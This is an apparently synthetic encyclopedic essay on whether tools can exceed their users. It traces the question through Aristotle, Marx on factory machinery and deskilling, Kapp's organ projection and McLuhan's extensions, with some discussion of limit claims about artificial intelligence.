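# Can human tools come to exceed their users? From Marx and McLuhan to artificial intelligence

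## What it means for a tool to exceed its user

A tool is something people make to serve a purpose its user sets. Hammers, looms and computer programs are all tools, and most tools do something better than the person using them, which is why people make them. For about two centuries, writers have worried that tools might go further and surpass people in skill, in judgement or in the power to decide what happens. Others have answered that no tool can exceed the intelligence that created it. The two sides often use "exceed" in different senses. It can mean being stronger, making better decisions, having a more capable mind or being in control, and whether a tool can exceed its user depends on which is meant.

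Several thinkers recur in the debate. Aristotle, in the *Politics* (about 350 BCE), imagined tools that do their work unaided. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote in her 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer that such a machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Karl Marx described in *Capital* (1867) how factory machinery takes over the worker's skill. The novelist Samuel Butler explored in *Erewhon* (1872) the idea that machines evolve and may overtake humanity. The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan argued in *Understanding Media* (1964) that technologies extend human faculties and change the people who rely on them. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in 1960 that a machine that could learn might outplay its designer.

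Aristotle's passage is part of his explanation of why a household needs slaves. He says that some instruments are lifeless, such as a ship's rudder, and others are living, such as the lookout, and he ranks the servant above all other instruments. He then allows an exception. Master craftsmen would need no servants, and masters no slaves, if every instrument could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", like the legendary statues of Daedalus or the self-moving tripods of the god Hephaestus, and if the shuttle could weave and the plectrum play the lyre with no hand to guide them. These imaginary tools would replace the servant but still obey the master.

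Earlier in the same book, Aristotle states a principle that is in tension with his example of the shuttle. He says that whoever can foresee with the mind is by nature the ruler, and whoever can only carry out the plan with the body is by nature the subject. On that principle, a tool with more foresight than its master would have the better claim to rule. Aristotle does not draw this conclusion, but many later writers, both fearful and reassuring, assume that intelligence and control go together, though in ordinary cases they often do not.

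### Four senses of "exceed"

A tool exceeds its user in performance when it does a task faster, more strongly or more accurately than the user can. A construction crane, for example, lifts loads that its operator could never lift. In *More than a tool*, a philosophical classification of technologies, Miroslav Vacura (2025) uses the crane to show that this kind of superiority barely changes the relation between person and tool. An experienced operator attends to the point where the load hangs and forgets the levers, much as a walker forgets the thigh muscles. Although the engine supplies the force, the operator controls every movement.

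Tools can exceed their users in more than strength. Marc Weber's 2021 essay for the Computer History Museum, *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, points out that Gutenberg's printing press was a modified wine press that people worked entirely by hand, yet it displaced teams of highly trained scribes and effectively ended a profession some 4,500 years old. The press had no intelligence. Weather forecasting is a more recent case, which Michael Kowalski's essay *Power Tools* describes as a feat of gathering and combining data that clearly surpasses the limits of biological intelligence.

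A tool exceeds its user in judgement when it chooses better than its maker or user could, not merely when it calculates faster. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, which none of the engineers who built it could have done. Whether Deep Blue qualifies is debatable, since it won largely by examining enormous numbers of positions. *why machines may never be smarter than us*, a post on a Dalhousie University blog, argues that game-playing programs merely had more resources for trying untested plays and stumbled on winning strategies, and that people soon understood why those strategies worked and adopted them.

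That last point is weaker than it looks, because a student who can follow a proof has not shown that he could have found it. The point about speed is better, and it suggests a rough test. The user of a pocket calculator knows the procedure and would reach the same answer on paper in an afternoon, so the calculator exceeds him in performance only. Suppose instead that a chess player takes a week over a position and still prefers the worse move. The program's advantage then lies in the choice, and calling it "speed" explains very little. (A person could in principle carry out the program's whole search by hand, but not in a lifetime.)

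A tool exceeds people in general intelligence when its judgement is better than theirs across most intellectual tasks. Deep Blue could only play chess. Weber recalls that early artificial intelligence researchers had wanted a flexible intelligence that could play chess and also translate languages, and that a collection of brittle, single-purpose programs was not what they had hoped for. The usual example of a tool with general intelligence is still hypothetical. Vacura defines artificial general intelligence as a system that handles the same breadth of problems as a human being, as well or better, without separate training for each narrow task, and superintelligence as one with significantly higher capabilities than humans. In 2025 he counted both as not yet existing. Surpassing people at many separate tasks does not necessarily amount to surpassing them in general intelligence. In 2021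 Weber called the abilities of machines "spiky", thousands of times better than people at certain tasks and pitiful at others, and thought that people had kept their place by filling the gaps between the spikes.

The remaining sense is control. A tool exceeds its user in control when the user comes to serve it, or can no longer direct or stop it. On an assembly line, the belt moves at a fixed speed, and the worker has to finish one piece before the next arrives. He fits his movements, his breaks and to some extent his body to the belt. The belt exceeds him in this sense although it has no intelligence.

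So a person can lose control to something stupid. It is just as common for a tool to outperform people and remain under their control. A forecasting program can combine measurements better than any meteorologist, yet people still start it and switch it off. Even when a chess program beats its maker every time, people decide whether it plays. Vacura takes another example from the philosopher John Sullins. People have bred and trained dogs for thousands of years to serve human purposes, and a dog is less intelligent than its owner, yet no training makes its behaviour completely predictable or controllable. Vacura thinks that modern AI systems resemble dogs more than they resemble industrial robots.

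"Autonomy" can mislead here too. Vacura separates operational autonomy, the ability to act without direct human intervention, from independence of human practices and norms. A machine can have the first without the second. An industrial robot may run for months with nobody in the room, but its designers planned each movement in advance, and if something goes wrong an engineer can trace the movement back to an instruction.

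Because these senses are distinct, an argument that settles one may not settle another. The philosopher Barry Smith, who wrote *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) with the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe, told Digital Trends that a machine that cannot have a will cannot have an evil will, and that without an evil will there is nothing to be afraid of, though he granted that people can still be afraid. If computers have no will, his argument rules out a machine that turns against people on purpose. But people can still lose control to a tool that has no will, as workers do when they have to keep pace with an assembly line.

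### Makers, users and owners

The assembly line also shows that "the user" is too simple a description of the people involved with a tool. The maker designs the line, the user works at it, and the owner installs it, decides what it is for and sets its speed. A carpenter who makes his own mallet may fill all three roles, but in a factory one person almost never does. Saying that the belt controls the worker therefore partly means that the owner controls the worker through the belt. The owner still has full control of the belt itself. Aristotle's shuttle would also affect people differently. It would make life easier for the master and put the servant out of work, though a slave might not miss the work.

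Kowalski invents a story in which the three roles gradually separate over fifty years. Around 1970, a programmer named John writes software that imitates the sound of a jazz guitar. A few years later, he uses it to play a blues tune he composed. By about 1978, he has a program that generates a hundred blues tunes at a time based on his taste and experience, and a keyboard manufacturer invites him to work for it. It is now unclear who owns the songs. In 1982, a friend uses a synthesizer containing John's software to create his band's signature sound. In 2020, the two men's grandchildren produce large numbers of 1970s-style blues tunes by setting a couple of parameters.

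Kowalski tells the story to ask who deserves credit, and he places the turning point in 1978, when the program began to make musical decisions within limits that John had set. The story also bears on whether a tool can exceed its user. The commercial version plainly exceeds the grandchildren, who may be unable to write a blues tune at all. It exceeds John in output, producing a hundred tunes at a time, but it is doubtful that it exceeds him in judgement, because it applies his taste. A program can therefore surpass its user in judgement without surpassing its maker, so the claim that "the tool is better than we are" is incomplete unless it specifies who "we" are.

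### The claim that there is a limit

The limit claim is that no tool can exceed the intelligence of its makers. A crane can lift more than a person, so the claim's defenders must mean judgement or general intelligence rather than performance. The claim comes in three forms, each based on different reasons.

The argument that a creation cannot exceed its source takes three forms. The philosophical form holds that a cause cannot give what it lacks, so a mind cannot produce a greater mind. The second form holds that a program yields only what its programmer put in. A speaker in Mind Matters' *Sorry, AI can’t do our thinking for us* (2019) argues that writing a better program takes creativity, which a computer could show only if a programmer had put it there, so the credit belongs to the programmer. The third, newer form holds that a model trained on human work cannot surpass the people whose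 work it learned from. Mind Matters' *AI Ascends — But Not Above Its Teachers* (2025) states this conclusion in its title and compares calling language models such as ChatGPT intelligent to calling the holdings of the Library of Congress intelligent.

The three forms can fail separately. Someone may reject the metaphysical principle and still think that training on human text limits how capable an AI can become. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, directly denies the data form. It says that nothing in theory prevents a student from exceeding its teacher, and treats as a separate question whether present methods and data are enough.

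In all three forms, "those who made it" is ambiguous. A chess program might beat each of its programmers and lose to a grandmaster who had no part in making it. A language model's makers could include both the few hundred or thousand engineers who built it and the millions of people who wrote its training text. A model might exceed each of these people individually, the best of them in every field, or what they could all do together. These are very different achievements, and an argument against the last does not rule out the first. According to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith's book argues more broadly that no one can engineer machines that surpass human intelligence.

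### A recent defence of human primacy

In *AI; A Human Future* (2025), Ehsan Shahghasemi, a communications scholar at the University of Tehran, argues that people have feared their inventions before and have always adapted to them and kept control. He traces computing from prehistoric tallies to the punched-card machines of the 1890 United States census, then reviews two centuries of worry about machines. His examples include Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Marx, Butler's *Erewhon*, E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", and films from *Metropolis* to *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He regards the current alarm as the latest instance of this recurring fear.

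Shahghasemi's main argument is that AI lacks two properties, which he takes from the French social theorist Jacques Ellul. It is not self-moving, because it cannot initiate actions or define objectives and relies on human programming, data and goals. It is also not self-augmenting, because it cannot upgrade itself without outside intervention. It therefore stays within the intentions and constraints of its creators. A self-driving car, for example, can find its way through traffic but cannot choose a different purpose. Shahghasemi draws support from Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher who held that human intelligence depends on having a body and practical experience of the world, and from John Searle, who argued that a computer can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them.

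Most of this concerns control, as Shahghasemi's discussion of chess shows. By his account, Dreyfus had maintained that no computer could ever beat him at the game, and Deep Blue's victory proved him wrong. Shahghasemi, then a teenager, followed the match on television and lay awake for many nights wondering what else Dreyfus had been wrong about. He now grants that many of Dreyfus's predictions failed but keeps Dreyfus's central argument. This is consistent, because a machine may outplay Kasparov without having purposes of its own. But he concedes that the machine is better in at least one field, so his position supports the limit claim less than its tone suggests. He adds that humans could still direct AI if it became "dominant", which makes sense only if dominance means superior ability and not command.

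Shahghasemi's argument has a gap where control is concerned. He reasons that because a machine's goals come from its creators, it cannot overwhelm human agency. But his own historical review includes a counterexample. He quotes Marx's remark that in the factory it is "the instruments of labor that employ the worker", and those instruments had only the goals their makers and owners gave them. "Humanity" kept control of the power loom only in the sense that some people did, while hand weavers in the north of England were breaking machines.

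Shahghasemi writes that AI systems merely execute predefined instructions, which fairly describes older industrial robots. Vacura puts systems built on neural networks in a separate class because their designers can train them towards a goal but cannot fully predict or plan what they will do. Shahghasemi's denial of self-augmentation describes AI as he found it in late 2024, when he submitted the article. Later systems could prove it false without settling whether any machine understands anything, which is the subject of Searle's thesis.

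## How skill moves from the worker into the machine: Marx

Marx's account of the factory explains how workers can lose control to machinery that has no purposes of its own. His long chapter on the subject, "Machinery and Modern Industry" in *Capital Volume One* (1867), draws heavily on factory inspectors and manufacturers. He had already worked through much of this material in the *Grundrisse*, a set of notebooks from 1857 and 1858 that he never published.

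### From tool to machine

Marx opens the chapter by asking what separates a tool from a machine. Writers on mechanics treated a machine as a complicated tool, since both reduce to levers, screws and wedges. Others said that a person drives a tool, while an animal, water or wind drives a machine. Marx rejects both answers. The second would make an ox-drawn plough a machine and Claussen's circular loom, which wove 96,000 picks (passes of the weft thread) a minute, a mere tool, because a single labourer worked it. If a steam engine drove the same loom, it would be a machine.

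Marx himself defines a machine as a mechanism that, once in motion, performs with its tools the operations that a worker used to perform with similar tools. Fully developed machinery has three parts. The motor supplies the power, a transmission of shafts, gears and belts carries and regulates it, and the working machine acts on the material with spindles, needles or saws that a craftsman would recognise. Marx traces the industrial revolution to the working machine. The steam engine had existed since the late seventeenth century but started no revolution before 1780. Machines with many tools then created the need for a better engine. Marx begins the story in 1735 with John Wyatt's donkey-powered spinning machine, which Wyatt described as a machine "to spin without fingers".

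Spinning shows this transfer. At a spinning wheel, the spinner's foot supplies the power while her hand does the skilled work of drawing out and twisting the thread. The machine took over this skilled work first. The worker still supplied the power, and now she also had to watch the machine and correct its mistakes. An owner could then replace her muscles with another source of power, such as a waterwheel.

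Once tools are built into a machine, the worker's hands no longer limit how many can run at once. Marx reports that Germans tried to make one spinner work two wheels at once, with both hands and both feet, but this was too difficult. A later treadle wheel had two spindles, but people who could spin two threads together were "almost as scarce as two-headed men". The spinning jenny had twelve to eighteen spindles from the start. By 1858, according to a lecture by a Mr Baynes of Blackburn, two and a half workers could look after 450 spindles. Marx calculates that in a week they spun about 366 pounds of cotton with 150 hours of labour, which would have taken hand spinners 27,000 hours.

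On Marx's figures, a mill worker produced 180 times as much yarn as a hand spinner because each mill worker looked after 180 spindles, not because a spindle was quicker than a woman at her wheel. He assumes that a hand spinner makes thirteen ounces in sixty hours, and 450 spindles produce 366 pounds only if each also makes thirteen ounces in a sixty-hour week. (He writes that a spindle makes this much "working ten hours", but his total works only if he means ten hours a day.)

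A machine can also supply accuracy that extra hands cannot. Henry Maudslay's slide rest, from the first decade of the nineteenth century, holds a cutting tool and guides it along the metal on a lathe. Marx observes that it replaces the hand itself rather than a particular tool. He quotes the opinion that it shapes parts with a precision that "no accumulated experience of the hand of the most skilled workman could give". The slide rest thus surpassed the craftsman in performance, but people still had to decide what to cut.

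### The worker as attendant

Marx calls the stage before the factory "manufacture", in the literal sense of making by hand. Employers had already divided the work into small steps, but each step had to suit a human body. With machinery, engineers could analyse the process without asking how hands would carry it out, and solve each phase with mechanics or chemistry. When envelopes were made by hand, one worker folded the paper, another gummed it, and others turned the flap and embossed the emblem. A single machine later did all of this and made more than 3,000 envelopes an hour.

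The machine then set the pace of work as well as the method. Marx says that a factory worker must learn from childhood to fit his movements to the uniform motion of an automaton. Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who praised the factory system in his *Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), found it nearly impossible to turn people past puberty into useful factory hands. Marx writes that when a machine takes over a tool, the worker's skill in using that tool also "passes over to the machine". The old ranking of specialists disappears, and all machine-minding tends to be reduced to one level. A few engineers and mechanics remained to look after the machinery, and children fed it material. Since the motion came from the machinery, an employer could replace workers without interrupting the work.

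Marx supports this with the employers' statement that an operative could learn the skill in six months. They made such statements in disputes with their workers, so they had a strong reason to understate the skill.

The *Grundrisse* goes further and calls the machine "itself the virtuoso", with a soul of its own in the mechanical laws that act through it. This is a figure of speech, and so, strictly, is the statement that skill "passes over". Engineers find a mechanical procedure that yields the same thread, without the machine acquiring a spinner's touch. The spinner still has her skill, at least until she loses it through disuse, but her employer no longer needs it. Marx recognises this when he turns to wages. Once a machine handles the tool, he writes, the worker becomes unsaleable, like paper money that the law has withdrawn from circulation. He says that the power loom displaced 800,000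 English weavers, and that many with families lived for years on twopence halfpenny a day.

### Who employs whom

Shahghasemi quoted Marx as saying that the instruments of labour employ the worker, but the standard English translations differ on this line. Samuel Moore and Edward Aveling's 1887 translation has "the instruments of labour that employ the workman", while in Ben Fowkes's 1976 translation "the conditions of work" employ the worker. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie uses Fowkes's wording in *Marx and the Machine* (1984) and explains the phrase as the means of production in their social form as capital. Fowkes is closer to Marx's German word, *Arbeitsbedingung*, which means a condition of labour. The older wording can suggest that the machine itself commands the worker, whereas "conditions of work" points towards whoever owns them.

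Marx also applies the remark to every kind of capitalist production, including workshops where people used hand tools, but he says the reversal first acquires "technical and palpable reality" in the factory. A weaver who worked at home on a merchant's loom already depended on the merchant, but he could stop for a break.

Marx uses two of Ure's descriptions of the factory to distinguish machinery from its use by capital. In one, many kinds of workers skillfully tend a system of machines. In the other, the factory is a vast automaton made up of mechanical and intellectual organs, all subordinate to a self-regulating moving force. Marx says that the first description fits any possible large-scale use of machinery, and that the second fits its use by capital. The same engine and looms could appear in either. Marx also argues in the *Grundrisse* that machinery makes the worker dependent only because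 he works for a wage, and that it would remain useful if it ceased to be capital.

Marx shows that owners regularly refused machines when people were cheaper, which suggests that better performance does not give machines a power of their own. Americans had invented a stone-breaking machine, but the English did not use it because the "wretch" who broke stones by hand was paid so little. In some places, women rather than horses still hauled canal boats. Employers compare a machine's price with the wages it saves, so they may not buy it even if it outperforms a worker many times over.

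Marx had put the problem more dramatically on 14 April 1856, at a London banquet for a newspaper of the Chartists, the working-class movement for the vote. In his *Speech at anniversary of the People's Paper*, he said that all our progress seemed to result in "endowing material forces with intellectual life" while reducing human life to a material force. On its own, the sentence could come from a modern warning about intelligent machines, but Marx also said that man seemed to become enslaved "to other men or to his own infamy", and his remedy was for working people to master the new forces rather than get rid of them.

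For Marx, therefore, the machine has more control than the worker only as capital's instrument. In Marx's economics, however, competition also limits what owners can do. A manufacturer who keeps his hand looms out of kindness while his rivals install power looms will soon go out of business, so capital's control does not mean that any particular capitalist could have chosen otherwise.

### The general intellect

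The best-known pages of the *Grundrisse* are the "Fragment on Machines", a name that *General Intellect*, an article in the philosophy journal *Krisis*, dates to the early 1960s. In them Marx treats machines as stored knowledge. He writes that nature builds no locomotives, telegraphs or self-acting spinning mules. *Marx on the power of knowledge; the control of nature; socialism* quotes him calling them ["organs of the human brain, created by the human hand"]. Fixed capital is machinery and other equipment that lasts through many rounds of production. Its growth, Marx argues, shows how far "general social knowledge" has become a direct force of production and how far the "general intellect" has come to govern the conditions of social life.

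Marx wrote "general intellect" in English in the middle of a German text. In *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* (2019), the philosopher of technology Matteo Pasquinelli connects the phrase with the March of Intellect, the movement for popular education in the 1820s, and finds "general intellect of the country" in *The London Magazine* in 1828. There it referred to the minds of a better-educated public, while Marx uses it for what a whole society knows and has built into its industry.

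This explains how a machine can exceed the individual worker and still be entirely a human product. Nobody in a cotton mill, not even the engineer, knew everything that had gone into a spinning mule, from smelting the iron to cutting the gears. A spinner who competed with it was competing with the accumulated work of thousands of people, most of them dead. *Capital* says that the individual operative's skill vanishes as "an infinitesimal quantity" beside the science, the physical forces and the mass of labour in the factory system.

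On the limit claim, Marx gives good reason to think that a tool can embody more than any one of its makers knows, but none to think that it can embody more than society as a whole knows, because all the knowledge in the machine came from society. Embodying knowledge is also less than having it. A spinning mule works according to the laws of mechanics, but unlike an apprentice who understands a few of them, it cannot use them to solve a new problem.

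Scholars disagree about how much to rely on the Fragment. Martin Spence (2019), in *Marx against Marx*, points out that the term "general intellect" appears nowhere else in Marx's work, and argues that the Fragment is mainly about fixed capital. Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, argues that Marx wrote these pages before he had developed categories such as relative surplus value (the extra profit from cutting the labour time needed to produce the worker's wage), and that *Capital* superseded their conception. But the idea of accumulated knowledge in machinery does not depend on the Fragment, because Marx keeps it in *Capital* without using the term "general intellect".

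Marx is more optimistic about machinery in the Fragment than in *Capital*. In the 1973 English translation of the *Grundrisse*, the human being comes to stand beside production as its "watchman and regulator". Marx adds that capital unintentionally reduces human labour to a minimum, and that this will benefit workers once they are free. In *Capital*, the attendant also stands beside the machine and watches it, but Marx calls the lightening of the labour a sort of torture, because the machine takes all the interest out of the work without shortening the hours.

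### Was Marx a technological determinist?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. Many readers have found it in one sentence of Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847): "The hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", and the steam mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) opens with this sentence. Marx's historical claim is doubtful. MacKenzie cites the medieval historian Marc Bloch, whose work suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand mills, since a central water mill made it easier to collect dues.

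MacKenzie separates two claims that determinists tend to treat as one: that machines make history, and that technical change has no social causes. A full determinist needs both, and MacKenzie doubts that Marx held either. In the preface to an 1859 book, Marx says that economic relations correspond to a stage in the development of the "forces of production". This is technological determinism only if the forces of production are simply technology. Shaw defends a determinist reading in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord* (1979), but concedes that the forces of production include workers' skill, knowledge and experience. MacKenzie replies that people then make history at least as much as machines do.

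His better argument comes from the order of events in *Capital*, where machines appear late. First, merchants turn impoverished artisans into employees who work at the same looms as before. Employers then gather workers under one roof and divide their tasks so finely that a wire may pass through the hands of ninety-two specialists before it becomes a needle. Production still depends on manual skill, and skilled workers can refuse to work. Machines let employers produce without relying on them. Marx thought one could write a history of the inventions made since 1830 solely to arm capital against workers' revolts.

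A case from Chicago in the 1880s, which MacKenzie takes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, fits this well. It shows that a tool can help an owner control workers even when it does the job worse than they do. Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines in his agricultural machinery plant and had unskilled workers run them. The castings were worse than before and cost more. He abandoned the machines after three years, but by then they had destroyed the moulders' union.

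But *Capital* also has passages that support the determinists. Marx says that machine spinning made machine weaving "a necessity", and that the two together required changes in bleaching, printing and dyeing. As machines grew larger and engineers turned from wood to iron, handicraft could no longer produce the parts. MacKenzie's reading therefore fits the arrival of machinery better than it fits each later step. He also admits that the evidence about motives is weak, since much of it comes from inventors' recollections and from enthusiasts like Ure. Marx seems to have held slightly different views at different times, and the wider debate about whether technology follows its own course does not depend on what he thought.

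### Deskilling and the self-acting mule

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, extended Marx's chapter to the twentieth century in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers study how workers do a job, move the planning into an office and leave the workers with simple tasks that lower-paid workers can do. Castellucci (2022) calls this "deskilling" thesis a classic in the history, sociology and economics of industrial work. Charles Babbage had set out part of the reasoning in 1832, before Marx's book. He explained that an employer who divides the work can buy exactly the skill each step requires. If one person does everything, the employer has to pay for someone who can do the hardest step.

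David Noble's research on machine tools, which MacKenzie summarises, gives Braverman some support. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate a metal-cutting machine. With record-playback, the machine recorded a machinist's movements as he made the part once, and then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer wrote out the movements as instructions. MacKenzie reports that it is far from clear that only numerical control could have worked. An engineer who had helped to develop both told Noble that record-playback left control with the machinist, while numerical control gave it to management. Industry chose numerical control. Yet Noble also found that managers still needed skilled machinists. Drills wander, cutters wear down and clamped metal springs back, so without experienced people nearby the automatic machines produced scrap or wrecked themselves.

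Cotton spinning is a harder test, since Marx relied on it. A spinning mule has a carriage that moves out to draw and twist the threads, then back in to wind them. On the early mules, a skilled man guided the return. The Manchester engineer Richard Roberts patented a self-acting mule in 1825 and improved it in 1830, after which the machine also made the return. Ure called it "a creation destined to restore order among the industrious classes", and Marx quoted him as evidence of what machinery was for.

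The new machines did not bring order. According to MacKenzie, a 1979 article by the economic historian William Lazonick found that in Lancashire the adult male spinners, now called minders, remained the chief operatives. They built a strong union, won standard wage lists that protected their pay, and kept a fair degree of control over their conditions. When ring spinning, a different process, arrived in New England, its supporters recommended it as a curb on "obstreperous" workers, by which they meant the minders of self-acting mules.

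Lazonick's explanation centers on the piecers, the assistants who joined broken threads. British employers found the minders' authority over them indispensable, and this affected the machinery. Owners had reason to use mules slightly less automatic than engineers could have made them. On a more automatic mule, an inattentive minder could hide a tangle inside the wound yarn, whereas on a less automatic one, a lapse could break several hundred threads at once and reduce the minder's piece-rate earnings. In *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique*, Lazonick (1981) compares British and American spinning in the later nineteenth century and again finds that relations between employers and workers affected the choice of machine.

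The self-acting mule took over an operation that had required a trained man, but the minders kept their position through organisation and through their authority over other workers, neither of which a machine can take over. Their case shows that workers can lose part of a skill without losing their position. Castellucci contrasts Lazonick's account, in which technology and social institutions integrate workers into the system, with the conflict that Braverman and other radicals emphasise. The minders' history is consistent with both, because they had a place in the system but had to fight for it.

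MacKenzie concludes that deskilling is no more than "a tendency", because employers want profit and skill gets in the way of it only in some circumstances. Machinery also creates skills as it removes others. MacKenzie's example in 1984 was computer programming, and he cites the historian Raphael Samuel's view that nineteenth-century capitalism created many more skills than it destroyed. Hand-loom weavers, however, seldom acquired the new skills.

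### From the division of labour to artificial intelligence

Pasquinelli applies this tradition to AI in *The Eye of the Master* (2023). He argues that AI developed more by imitating how human labour is organised than by imitating the brain. His model case is Babbage's calculating engines. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had divided the making of mathematical tables among a few mathematicians, who chose the formulas, a group of planners, and several dozen people who only had to add and subtract. Babbage set out to mechanise the work of this last group. In Pasquinelli's account, once managers have broken mental work into simple steps, the division of labour already provides the outline of a machine, and that machine lets its owner measure and control the work. He extends the account to neural networks, beginning with Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the 1950s, which learned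 to classify visual patterns. That task had previously required a trained eye.

Pasquinelli's theory fits language models better than it fits looms. A spinning mule contained the knowledge of spinners and engineers only indirectly, through its design. A language model learns from what millions of people wrote, and a company owns the result. This is close to the *Grundrisse*'s description of capital absorbing the knowledge and skill of the "social brain". The theory also gives a reason to ask who owns a capable system before asking what its goals are. Heinrich's and Spence's doubts about the Fragment only partly weaken the theory, because the history of Babbage and de Prony does not depend on the phrase "general intellect".

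The theory explains less about how far such a system can go. Copying explains how a machine reaches the worker's level. Record-playback is the purest example, since the machine could repeat only the cuts that a machinist had made. But engineers designed the slide rest and the envelope machine by analysing the process without regard to human hands, as Marx says, and they arrived at methods that no craftsman had used. A machine built by human labour can therefore do a job in a way, and to a standard, that no labourer ever did.

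## How a tool changes the person who relies on it: McLuhan and the evidence

Marx's spinner kept her skill for as long as she practised it, though no employer would pay for it once the machine had arrived. People can also lose a skill while they keep their jobs, if they leave part of the work to a device and get worse at doing that part without it. Marshall McLuhan published the best-known version of this idea in 1964, starting from the human body instead of the factory. Researchers have recently begun to measure a similar effect among people who use AI.

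### Tools as projected organs

Like Marx, the German geographer Ernst Kapp was a keen reader of Hegel and got into trouble with the authorities. After a sedition case in 1849 he fled to Sisterdale, a small German colony in Texas, where he farmed before returning to Germany in 1865. Esposito (2019), in *En el principio era la mano*, thinks that life on the frontier encouraged Kapp's interest in how tools relate to anatomy. Kapp's *Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (1877) was one of the first philosophical books on technology.

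Its central term is "organ projection". Kapp argued that when people make a tool, they reproduce a part of the body in some outside material. The hand is the model for all other tools, because it is both an organ and a person's first tool, and the Greek word *organon* covered both meanings. The hammer copies the hand and arm, and many later tools copy the hammer. Kapp saw the arm in the axe, the eye in the lens and the nerves in the telegraph network. organism.earth's *Ernst Kapp* reproduces a sentence in which he extends the term to scientific balances and even the sound waves of the human voice.

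Descartes and his followers had explained living bodies as machines. Kapp reversed the comparison and held that machines imitate bodies and that nobody should confuse the two. Esposito illustrates this with a portrait of Louis XVI, whose resemblance to the king doesn't mean that the king is made of paint.

Kapp also thought that tools change the people who make them, mostly by educating them. In his view, other animals only perceive the world, while human beings come to understand it by handling it and become conscious of themselves by reflecting on the work of their hands. He introduces projection with an exchange at the Berlin Philosophical Society in the early 1860s, which opens the English *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (2018). One speaker had said that human beings must invent their own way of life, and so create themselves. The socialist Ferdinand Lassalle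 answered that this "absolute self-production" was the most profound thing about them.

The theory is weak as a history of invention. No human limb turns like a wheel, and Marx had already described engineers who designed machinery without asking how hands would do the job. We also can't infer from projection how good a tool can be. A tool can derive from an organ and still outperform it, as a lens may copy the eye but show what the naked eye cannot see.

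### From strain to service

*Operations of Culture*, an essay on Kapp in the journal *Grey Room*, detects Kapp's influence in McLuhan, although a resemblance does not prove that McLuhan had read him. McLuhan shared the premise that technologies extend the body, but he was much less sure than Kapp that the extension educates anyone. *The Gadget Lover*, the fourth chapter of McLuhan's *Understanding Media*, begins with Narcissus, the youth of Greek myth who gazed at his reflection in the water. McLuhan insists that Narcissus mistook the reflection for another person, and did not fall in love with himself as people usually say. This extension of himself numbed him until he could no longer respond to anything else, including the nymph Echo.

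McLuhan's account of technology begins with strain on the body. He borrows the idea from two medical researchers, Hans Selye and Adolphe Jonas, though he admits that they were not trying to explain inventions. They held that when the body cannot find or avoid the source of an irritation, it protects the nervous system by isolating the organ concerned. In McLuhan's example, writing and money sped up trade, which meant heavier loads, and the burden on people's feet led to the wheel.

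The wheel then takes over the work of the foot. McLuhan calls this both an "extension" and an "amputation", because the function has left the body and continues outside it. Once separate, the function also becomes far more intense, since a wheel can carry more and travel faster than feet. McLuhan thought the nervous system could bear this only by going numb. He compares the effect to a device dentists used, which played noise through headphones until the patient no longer felt the drill. Because of the numbness, people do not recognise the tool as a part of themselves. In a 1969 *Playboy* interview, included in Kuhns's (2024) collection *McLuhan on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, he said that people are as unaware of what a new technology does to them as a fish is of water.

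The remaining senses then adjust. McLuhan pictures sensation as a fixed total of 100 per cent in which only the proportions can vary. If sound grows stronger, touch, taste and sight must change too. He says that when film-makers added sound to films, mime and bodily movement mattered less. He calls this rebalancing "closure" and treats it as automatic.

Finally, the user serves the device. McLuhan writes that by living with our technologies we relate to them as servomechanisms, which are mechanisms that continually correct themselves to follow a signal, as a ship's steering engine follows the helm. In his account the person is the servomechanism, since a man in a canoe must keep adjusting to the canoe, a cowboy to his horse and an executive to his clock. The executive eats when the clock shows one o'clock, although it has no purposes and gives no orders. The clock controls him in the same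 sense as an assembly line controls its workers, except that he chooses to buy a watch without being forced.

McLuhan makes his most quoted remark on the subject a few lines later, when he writes that human beings become "the sex organs of the machine world", as bees are for plants. Plants cannot move to breed with one another, but a bee looking for food carries pollen between them and unintentionally helps them multiply and vary. McLuhan suggests that people do the same for machines. They build, improve and combine machines because they want wealth and convenience, and the machine world brings them wealth much as the flower gives the bee nectar. Samuel Butler had made a similar comparison in the nineteenth century.

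The comparison does not assume that machines have wishes, and it explains how a kind of machine can spread and improve without anyone intending the overall result. But it leaves out that engineers and their employers can design machines and decide together to stop making a particular kind, even if competition makes stopping expensive, while bees cannot design flowers or agree to stop visiting a species.

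McLuhan expected computers to fit this scheme too. He wrote in *Understanding Media* that computers seemed to think but lacked the full interrelation of processes that makes for consciousness, and that even a conscious computer would be an extension of our consciousness, as a telescope is of the eye or a ventriloquist's dummy is of the ventriloquist. But a ventriloquist supplies all of the dummy's lines, while astronomers build telescopes to find things they don't already know about. Calling a machine an extension of its user therefore tells us very little about whether it can exceed that user.

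### "We shape our tools"

The line most often used to sum up McLuhan, "We shape our tools and thereafter our tools shape us," comes from his friend Father John Culkin, a Jesuit professor of communication at Fordham University in New York. Culkin used it in an article about McLuhan in the *Saturday Review* of 18 March 1967. A 2013 post on the line's origin, *We shape our tools and thereafter our tools shape us*, reports that it appears in none of McLuhan's published works. Jones and Hafner also credit Culkin in *Afterword*.

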